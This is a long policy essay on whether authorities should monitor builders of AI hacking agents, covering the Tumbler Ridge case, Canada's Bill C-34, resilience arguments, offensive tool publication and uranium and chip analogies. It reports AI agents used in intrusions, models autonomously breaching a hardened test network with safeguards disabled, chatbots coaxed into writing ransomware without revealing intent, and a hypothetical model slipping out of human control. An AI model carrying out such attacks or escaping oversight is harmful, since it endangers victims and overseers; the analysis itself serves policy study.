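Vetting continued after the controls ended. In the weeks that followed, FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* described Mythos 5 as open only to a group that the US government had approved. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement of that version.

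Vetting seems sensible for a model far ahead of the rest, because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws first. But the attackers described here have mostly not needed the best model. The Korean suspect probably used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, and FedScoop reports Anthropic's finding that "less capable" models could find and exploit flaws in the same way.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

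A company that bans a user must also decide whether to tell the police. The case that has most shaped this debate involves an ordinary chatbot account, rather than an autonomous agent, and a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations that described scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa. OpenAI investigated the account, which belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, and banned it. Staff considered referring it to the police but decided not to, as the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI judged that the conversations did not show a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", which was its test for referral, as quoted by The Standard.

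Van Rootselaar opened a second account despite OpenAI's systems to prevent this. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company discovered the account only after police had named her. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

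There is a dispute about who made the decision in June 2025. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that its leaders refused (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI has declined to give the province the conversations, and in October it went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). So outsiders still can't judge how alarming the messages were, or whether a reasonable reviewer would have reported them to the police.

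The province claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but a call would not have been the first warning. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and about firearms in the home, while OpenAI had only the text of the chats. CIGI uses this to argue against a duty to report, because companies lack the context to interpret what they read. It seems to me that the same facts also support a duty to report, since the police lacked the chats, and somebody who had both the chats and the context might have seen the danger.

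### What changed in Canada

OpenAI changed its rules faster than Canada changed its laws. In a letter to the federal AI minister later that February, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. Global News reports that some months earlier, the company had stopped requiring reviewers to identify all three of a target, a method and a date before making a referral, because users planning violence don't always mention them all. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

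The minister, Evan Solomon, also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the RCMP should see it (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in September, after mediation failed.

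The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the online safety bill that the federal government introduced in June, is milder than the duty to report dangerous users that many people expected. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies must also tell a new regulator how many times they notified the police and publish their criteria, "if any", for doing so, which apparently means that a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it has none.

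British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but complained that it lacked the reporting duty her government had asked for (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)) expects the committee to consider amendments in the new year, and since the government has a majority, the minister will decide which ones succeed.

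Very little of this would apply to someone building a hacking agent. The bill's police provisions concern death and serious bodily harm, and its definition of a chatbot as something that can simulate a human relationship does not really fit a model receiving instructions from ARTEX. OpenAI's published rules on contacting the police have a similar focus. Apart from its own referrals, OpenAI (2026) gives user data to governments in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If a customer used its models to steal data from a bank, OpenAI might close the account without telling the police unless they asked.

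### Somewhere to report

A company that wants to report a suspicious builder needs an office that can understand the report. A local police station probably won't know what to do with an AI agent's logs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI-related threats to national security. It also recommends that officials regularly interview employees of the leading AI companies and place resident inspectors inside those companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants.

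The hotline proposal is meant for much larger dangers than a lone hacker. In one of its scenarios, employees worry that a new model is slipping out of human control and don't know whom to call. But an AI company could also use the hotline to report a customer's agent, and a programmer could use it to report something alarming on a code-sharing site. The hotline would be cheap and would not require monitoring the public. Its value depends on what callers choose to report, and in July 2026 a caller would have had little to report about ARTEX.

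Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, proposes that companies first publish their standards for reporting to the police, along with yearly totals of the reports they already make (Geist, 2026). If those standards are too strict, he would have the government write uniform ones. Emily Laidlaw, another law professor, told The Canadian Press (2026) that a legal duty to report is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". If companies were penalized for failing to report but not for false alarms, they would send the police many ambiguous chats, and officers would have to find the missing context for each one.

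### Models that need no provider

The most obvious objection is that an attacker can download an open-weight model, which leaves no AI company to close the account or call the police. During the June controls, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) noted that Chinese open models were beginning to match the hacking abilities of the major US laboratories' models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, argued in the article that the controls therefore restricted only the organisations that needed to test their own systems.

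Supporters can reply that many people still rent a server to run such a model. The cloud company could check the customer's identity, but it can't easily tell an attack from any other work. Cloud providers promise not to look at what their customers are doing, and some have designed services so that they can't. ARTEX attackers also mostly chose Chinese models, and an American rule is hard to enforce against a Chinese company that hosts one.

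Controlling access mainly gives defenders time to fix the security flaws that the most capable models find. While only a few companies offer these models, vetting keeps most criminals from using them. If comparable open-weight models arrive a few months later, the benefit depends on how much defenders have fixed by then. The extra time is a good reason to vet access to the newest models, but vetting does not control who builds agents.

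### Surveillance by another hand

The other objection is that this is still monitoring, with a company doing the work. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations for plans to harm others, had staff review some of them, and might tell the police. Al-Sibai reports that users reacted angrily. After Tumbler Ridge, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

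Canada's Bill C-34 contains no duty to report, but the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's vague obligations, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, will push companies to watch conversations more closely and disclose more of them. The prediction about watching, at least, seems right, because a chatbot can't break off when a user threatens to kill someone unless software is reading what every user types. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy favours regulation, but it also warns against simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations. It would rather regulate how companies design their products.

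The strength of the objection depends on what the company looks at. Egan and Heim's scheme uses identity papers and billing records, and applies to a few very large customers. Scanning conversations covers every user, including those who have said nothing in public, and people tell chatbots things they would not post online. In that respect, it is more intrusive than an officer watching a public video and sending its maker a letter. The damage is limited because the government receives only what the company passes on or what the government can lawfully demand, but users may never find out that a reviewer has read their messages.

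The two objections also strengthen each other. An attacker who knows that AI companies read their customers' requests has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model, and ARTEX lets its users do that by changing a setting. The companies are then mostly scanning the conversations of people who had no reason to switch.

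## The case for acting only on harmful conduct and strengthening defences

The third camp would neither monitor builders nor require companies to do so. In its view, writing or publishing an AI agent deserves no more official attention than writing any other program. It wants police to step in when someone attempts harm, for example by trying to break into a bank's computers with an agent, and it wants public money spent on defences against such attempts. Police would not have to wait for damage, since a failed break-in is already a crime in most countries.

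### Defences that work whoever attacks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known version of this case. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to transform society over decades, with no sudden leap. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan's advice to policymakers is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and diffusion is the spread of the technology into ordinary use.

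The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues at length for strengthening defences. Freely available models trail the best ones by months, so blocking access to the best ones gains a few months at most. A government that wanted longer would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and eventually what researchers may publish, and it would have to do this again for the next dual-use technology. These restrictions could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared for it.

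The closest precedent that supporters of this approach have for investigating a builder is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on the technology. This history is good evidence that software is hard to contain. It is much weaker evidence that the spread of software is harmless, because encryption mostly protects people, while a hacking agent is built to break into systems.

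Kapoor and Narayanan use the better example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than any unaided person for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

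The resilience argument was made against restrictions on AI companies, so applying it to police visits takes some work. In that argument, an intervention is more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A register of builders would do at least the first two. A letter to someone who has announced a plan to cause chaos does only the first, and costs little. The argument is therefore strong against registers and broad surveillance, but much weaker against the letter.

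Resilience also requires many organisations to spend money on work that nobody notices when it succeeds. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for competence at coordinating such work. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

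Stronger defences help only if defenders know what to defend against, and so far they mostly do. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which the NCSC published on 24 November 2026, reports a marked rise since September in attacks that use ARTEX and five similar frameworks. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to the post as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. In a typical case, an agent might find in minutes a forgotten access key that nobody would otherwise have noticed for years. The frameworks also try so many things that they are easy to detect, although the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave ABC News a similar account.

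However, good practice could prevent many more attacks than it will. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, first published in 2021, used scans from nearly 500 organisations to measure how quickly they fixed known flaws. They took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. By comparison, the attackers in some of the ARTEX break-ins needed less than three hours.

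Defenders could also use AI to work faster, but this is difficult. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September post by David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, that explains why. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it protects. Chismon wrote that a company's directors might see little difference between a shutdown caused by a patch and one caused by an attack. These problems make it harder to follow the FBI's advice to let systems automatically isolate infected machines. They also mean that AI probably favours attackers in the short term, which is a problem for a policy that relies on defence.

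The most serious evidence against the idea that agents only repeat old attacks came a week after the NCSC's November post. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Each model tested began on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

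*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, built their own tools and devised new techniques. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

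The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. So the test doesn't show whether a well-staffed security team would have caught the models.

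Still, the November post describes what attackers were doing with cheap models, while the AISI test describes what the best models can do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience partly on the grounds that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If they are right, the post's reassuring finding could be out of date sometime in 2027, and there would be less reason to think resilience is enough.

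### Why defenders publish attack tools

The third argument is about defenders. Penetration testers have shared their attack tools for over twenty years. The standard example is Metasploit, a free framework that HD Moore started in 2003. It contains a library of exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of one flaw. With a client's permission, a tester scans the client's machines, picks an exploit that matches a flaw, enters the machine's address, and chooses a payload, the code that will run if the break-in works. The tester then finds out how far an intruder could get and reports the result to the client. After the client has fixed the flaw, the tester can run the same exploit again to check that the fix works.

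A successful test can show a hospital that a flaw in its booking system gives attackers access to patient records, which a list of software that needs updating can't. Published tools also let small organisations test their own systems cheaply, and newcomers learn security testing from them.

Researchers who build AI hacking agents have mostly continued to release their code. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined 15 prototypes and found that the teams behind ten of them had done so. The most common justification was that defenders need to prepare. One group withheld its code because it thought releasing it would do more harm than good. Happe and Cito favour openness. They treat AI harnesses like other general attack tools and recommend having a human approve risky steps to address the added danger of autonomy. That is sensible advice for honest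 testers, but someone who copies the code can remove the approval step.

Restricting who can buy a tool has a mixed record. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intruders, is sold only to buyers who pass a check. But *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) notes that most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were running cracked copies, which proves that criminals obtained it. The restriction may have achieved more than this count suggests, because the count excludes any criminals who gave up or used a worse tool.

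### Who gains more from a published tool

For years, both sides of this argument relied almost entirely on opinion. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that very little evidence supported either side, and set out to collect some. Litvak, then at the security firm Intezer, compared the code of 80 published tools with malware samples from known groups. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that attackers at every level reused the tools, from people who pasted code they barely understood to government agencies. Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, had used Metasploit for two years to gain initial access to networks. If the attack failed, investigators found only traces of a tool that anybody could have used.

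Defenders can also look for reused code. Litvak showed how to write detection rules for it, and Intezer used one shared library to find many samples of another group's tools that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed. But Litvak had no hard data on the benefits of publishing, and doubted that the all-in-one frameworks were worth publishing.

The Kenna data, which cover about 60,000 software flaws published from 2017 to 2020, are the best available on the harm. When someone released an exploit before a patch existed, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took slightly longer to fix those flaws, 63 days against 53, so early release did not speed up the fixes. Among flaws that attackers used, those with a published exploit saw almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without one.

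The 98-day figure is a strong argument against publishing exploits before patches. The factor of 15 is harder to interpret, because a flaw that is easy and valuable to exploit attracts both researchers and criminals, and some of those attacks would have happened anyway. About two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public exploit. Kenna Security, which commissioned the study, sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first.

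The study's remedy is to delay publication until organisations have had time to install the patch. This works for an exploit, which targets one flaw, but a harness like ARTEX has no corresponding patch, so there is no date after which it becomes safe to publish. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Richard Bejtlich of the security firm Corelight makes the more useful suggestion that people who release an attack tool should also release instructions for detecting it at the same time. Bejtlich objects that publication saves attackers the cost of developing tools and raises costs for defenders. On the evidence so far, published tools clearly help attackers, but nobody has measured the benefit to defenders well enough to say which effect is larger.

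### What punishing conduct looks like

Japan has some of the clearest cases of criminals using AI to write their code. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in IT, for creating a computer virus. Hayashi had asked several free chatbots for pieces of code without revealing his purpose, then combined them into ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Police found the ransomware while investigating a separate fraud, and knew of no victims. That October the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for this and other offences.

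Later cases involved actual break-ins. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using other people's passwords to enter Rakuten Mobile's systems and open phone lines for resale. They had used ChatGPT to improve the program they used for this. In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old on suspicion of unauthorised access and obstruction of business, over an attack in January that year on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, an internet café chain that held the details of over seven million customers. Japanese family courts hear the cases of suspects that age in private.

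None of these arrests required anyone to monitor people who build agents. But the Hayashi case does not quite fit the third camp's rule, because the crime was making the program, and no attack had taken place. Under a strict rule of waiting for an attempt, police could not have acted against Hayashi until the ransomware reached somebody's computer. Most supporters would probably accept this conviction, since the purpose was plainly criminal, but they then have to explain how to distinguish making a tool for crime from publishing one that criminals find useful.

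Enforcement is also slow, and it depends on where the attacker lives. The Kaikatsu Club arrest came more than ten months after the attack. In the ARTEX cases, the FBI had announced no arrests or charges by early December 2026. The suspect in the Korean bank attacks was probably in China, which does not extradite its own citizens, and foreign police cannot arrest a state's hackers while they work from inside that state. Korean or American agencies would have had much the same trouble monitoring these people, so these limits are a reason not to rely on punishment, but they don't support monitoring builders.

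### Harms too large or too fast to punish

Punishment offers no protection against the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Even with smaller attacks, speed is a problem. Cisco Talos warns that agent frameworks can work too fast for human staff to notice an intrusion, assess it and react, and expects the frameworks eventually to steal data and launch ransomware without human help.

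Supporters can answer that they also rely on defences, and that good ones work against people whom prison doesn't deter. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a biological attack, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill even with an AI's advice. Whether or not the attacker used AI, governments can require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, and can track dangerous materials. This is a good reply, but screening orders is a control on an input, which is the second camp's approach. The reply also works only if the attack has a physical step to guard. An attack on a power grid's software may have none, so the remaining defences are patching, manual controls and backups.

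The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on a more basic point. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will soon be able to do things they consider out of reach. If so, the slow recovery from computer worms is a poor guide, because defenders would not have years to catch up.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out acting before harm occurs, but they want stronger justification for it, particularly where a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk. Ordinary hacking clearly meets that condition, because updating software is less restrictive than monitoring programmers and stops more attacks. For a weapon against which no defence exists, a less restrictive measure would not be available, and their argument would depend on doubting that AI will give individuals such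 a weapon.

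## Does the comparison with enriched uranium and specialised chips hold?

Suppose a man writes online that he wants to kill as many people as he can, then asks suppliers for enriched uranium. The police in almost any country would investigate him, and hardly anyone would object. Supporters of monitoring ask why the police should treat him differently if he announces the same wish and builds an AI agent to carry it out.

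The argument doesn't depend on AI agents being as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The man would almost certainly fail, since no private person is known to have built a nuclear weapon. But he has declared a wish to kill and taken a step towards the means, which is enough reason for the police to want to know what he is doing. ChaosGPT's user did something similar in public.

However, the man has given the police two reasons for suspicion, and his request for uranium is much the stronger. The police would visit him for that even if he had never posted anything. Someone who downloads an agent harness and posts nothing gives them no such reason, because so many people download one for work or for fun. The example therefore persuades partly because of the uranium, and it should also be considered without it.

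### How nuclear controls reach one person

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that weapons need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating the two is difficult and expensive. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) calls this process, enrichment, the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 per cent or more.

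The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a weapon, after allowing for manufacturing losses, and not the minimum that a weapon needs. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so even a plant that extracted all of it would have to process about 3.6 tonnes to get 25 kilograms, which is too much for an individual to process at home.

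US law makes use of this bottleneck. Title 42 of the US Code, *The Public Health and Welfare* (govinfo), makes it a crime for anyone, inside or outside the country, to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon. Another section of Title 42 (govinfo) forbids owning or possessing enriched uranium or plutonium without a licence.

Licence holders then have to keep track of very small amounts. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, anyone who transfers a gram or more must report it by the end of the next working day. Licence holders must record where each item is, and many of those with more than 350 grams must physically count their stock at least once a year. Licence holders must also report a theft within an hour of discovering it. Another eCFR section requires some of them to run accounting systems that can detect a single employee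 falsifying records to hide a diversion. The accounting isn't exact, and the one-hour rule exempts small differences between the records and the physical count.

Between 1993 and 2025, countries reported to the IAEA 4,626 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of these were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded, so the record can't prove that the controls work, but it is what one would expect if 25 kilograms were extremely hard to get.

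These controls can reach individuals, as a case from Sydney shows. In May 2023 border officers stopped a parcel of radioactive items, and that August they searched a home under a warrant. ASNO's *Sydney man sentenced for importing nuclear material without permit*, an account by Australia's nuclear safeguards office, lists a small amount of plutonium and some depleted uranium among the imports. The buyer, Emmanuel Lidden, was trying to collect every element in the periodic table, according to Chemistry World's *Australian who ordered radioactive materials over the internet walks away from court*. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year good behaviour bond in April 2025. The Nightly's *Emmanuel Lidden* reports that the offences carried up to ten years in prison, that he lost his job as a trainee train driver, and that his lawyer called the official response "a massive overreaction".

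Lidden neither had nor announced a harmful aim. The permit rule still applied, because so few private individuals order plutonium that officials can question them all. A similar rule for AI agents would make everyone who downloads one a suspect, and Lidden's case suggests that harmless people might be treated the same way Lidden was.

### Treating chips like uranium

The best-known version of the comparison is about computer chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies training data for AI.

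Supporters of the comparison argue that chips resemble uranium in several ways. Few companies can make the best ones. The quantity of chips also matters, because the amount of computing used to train a model predicts its scores on standard tests, with a correlation above 95 per cent. Officials can also count chips, unlike ideas, because chips are physical objects. But the correlation is about training, and running a finished model takes far less hardware.

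In the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted buyers could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the list, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their digital authorisation is regularly renewed. Hendrycks and colleagues see the scheme as a way to gain time to strengthen defences, and don't expect it to be airtight.

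They also want chips to report their location. One way to do this is to have a server at a known place send the chip a message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and replies, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and using several servers narrows this down. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is good enough to identify the country in most cases, but it says nothing about who is using the chip or what for.

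People disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a trade association representing Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports tracking, said that Nvidia's own representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

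### Chip rules in late 2026

US controls on chip exports have tightened since 2022, but not steadily. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for exporting some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In November it tightened controls again with its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has US headquarters (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The department worried that chips sent to these countries would end up in China.

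The threshold for those data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard choice for training large models in 2023.

Location checks were not yet law in early December. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections, with no location signal, could satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman objects that smugglers could move the chips before a scheduled visit, and adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little or no notice. On 8 December, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI,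 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House had added the bill to its annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

The United States had also planned to control model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the export category for weights.

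### From uranium to agent code

Chips are a fairly good match for uranium, model weights are a poor one, and agent code is hardly a match at all. The table gives rough judgements.

| | Scarcity | Detectability | Cost of copying | Legitimate users | Clear line between peaceful and harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Very scarce | Good at licensed sites, patchy elsewhere | As much as the first batch | Nearly all holders, but almost no private individuals | Fairly clear, because inspectors can measure enrichment |
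| Advanced AI chips | Scarce | Good for big data centres, poor for single chips | Tens of thousands of dollars a chip | Nearly all | None |
| Model weights | Scarce only until someone publishes or leaks them | Very poor after release | Close to zero | Nearly all | None |
| Agent code | Not scarce | Easy if public, very poor if private | Close to zero | Nearly all for general agents, unknown for ARTEX | None in the code, since it depends on the target's permission |

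The main objection to the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is that AI has no equally scarce input. Nuclear controls work like a cartel, whose members control something that outsiders can't get without them. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have taken many of them to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. The essay also argues that AI is useful for almost everything, and that a technology isn't a weapon just because it makes weapons easier to build. It points out that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons", even though training more physicists also makes weapons easier to build.

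The point about smuggling doesn't persuade me that chip controls are useless. Nuclear technology has also leaked, for example from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran, and a control that raises costs can be worth having even if some people get around it. The essay's remaining argument is more relevant to individuals. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no equivalent of 25 kilograms for an agency to guard. A slightly worse hacking agent is still useful to a criminal, as ARTEX's users found with cheap models.

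*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agrees that chips and enriched uranium are both limited physical inputs, but stresses that AI lacks a line between peaceful and harmful use. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material, but an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. The article slightly overstates this difference, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can be reconfigured to enrich it for bombs. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample from the plant is, whereas inspecting ARTEX's code could not establish whether a bank had agreed to be its target.

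They conclude that governments can limit what people do with a technology even when they can't contain it. They cite a US–Soviet agreement that restricts how warships operate near each other without limiting the ships themselves. Applied to individuals, this is close to the third camp's position of acting on conduct.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the uranium comparison most seriously, offer little support for a register of people who build agents. They want to guard chips, the weights of the most dangerous models and access to hosted ones, but don't ask for controls on individual programmers. They doubt that traditional licensing would suit even AI companies, because good practice changes every year, and suggest making developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse instead.

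### Nuclear secrets that anyone can create

One part of nuclear law does apply to people who only write. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even a student who has never seen a classified document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that it is a crime to pass on this information with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break this law.

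In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had also used public sources, but the government argued that putting the ideas together created the danger. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and The Progressive then published the article.

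Phillips thought that if an average student could design a bomb, the government needed to guard plutonium better. Guarding plutonium is more or less how the world has coped with people knowing how bombs work. An agent's code is like the bomb design, except that anyone who has it can use it without having to obtain plutonium.

Zhang and Henderson think that an open-weight model might itself be "born secret" if people could extract nuclear weapons information from it. If the model is hosted and filters can block its answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. Neither idea affects someone who builds an ordinary hacking agent, because the act covers only nuclear information. Congress could pass a similar law for attack code, but penetration testers might then create state secrets through their routine work. Zhang and Henderson ask whether governments should focus on later steps rather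 than on information.

### Pathogens, explosives and synthetic DNA

Things that an individual can realistically obtain make better comparisons. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in the order. Congress tightened the rules the next year, and again after somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people.

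A US laboratory that wants to keep any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must now register with the government, and each person with access needs approval based on an FBI check. The FBI compares applicants' fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration and terrorism records, looking for grounds for refusal set out in law, such as a serious conviction or links to terrorism. Approval lasts for up to three years.

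The vetting of people who work with dangerous pathogens is the best precedent for a security agency checking named individuals who have done nothing wrong. The FBI doesn't have to find these people, because they must apply before they can work with the pathogen. But vetting has limits. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access, who died before any trial.

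Access to the organism triggers the check. Someone who types out a virus's genome, or writes software to analyse it, needs no approval. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be an FBI check on people who want to use a restricted model such as Mythos, or who handle its weights at work. A person writing a harness at home is more like someone who types out a genome.

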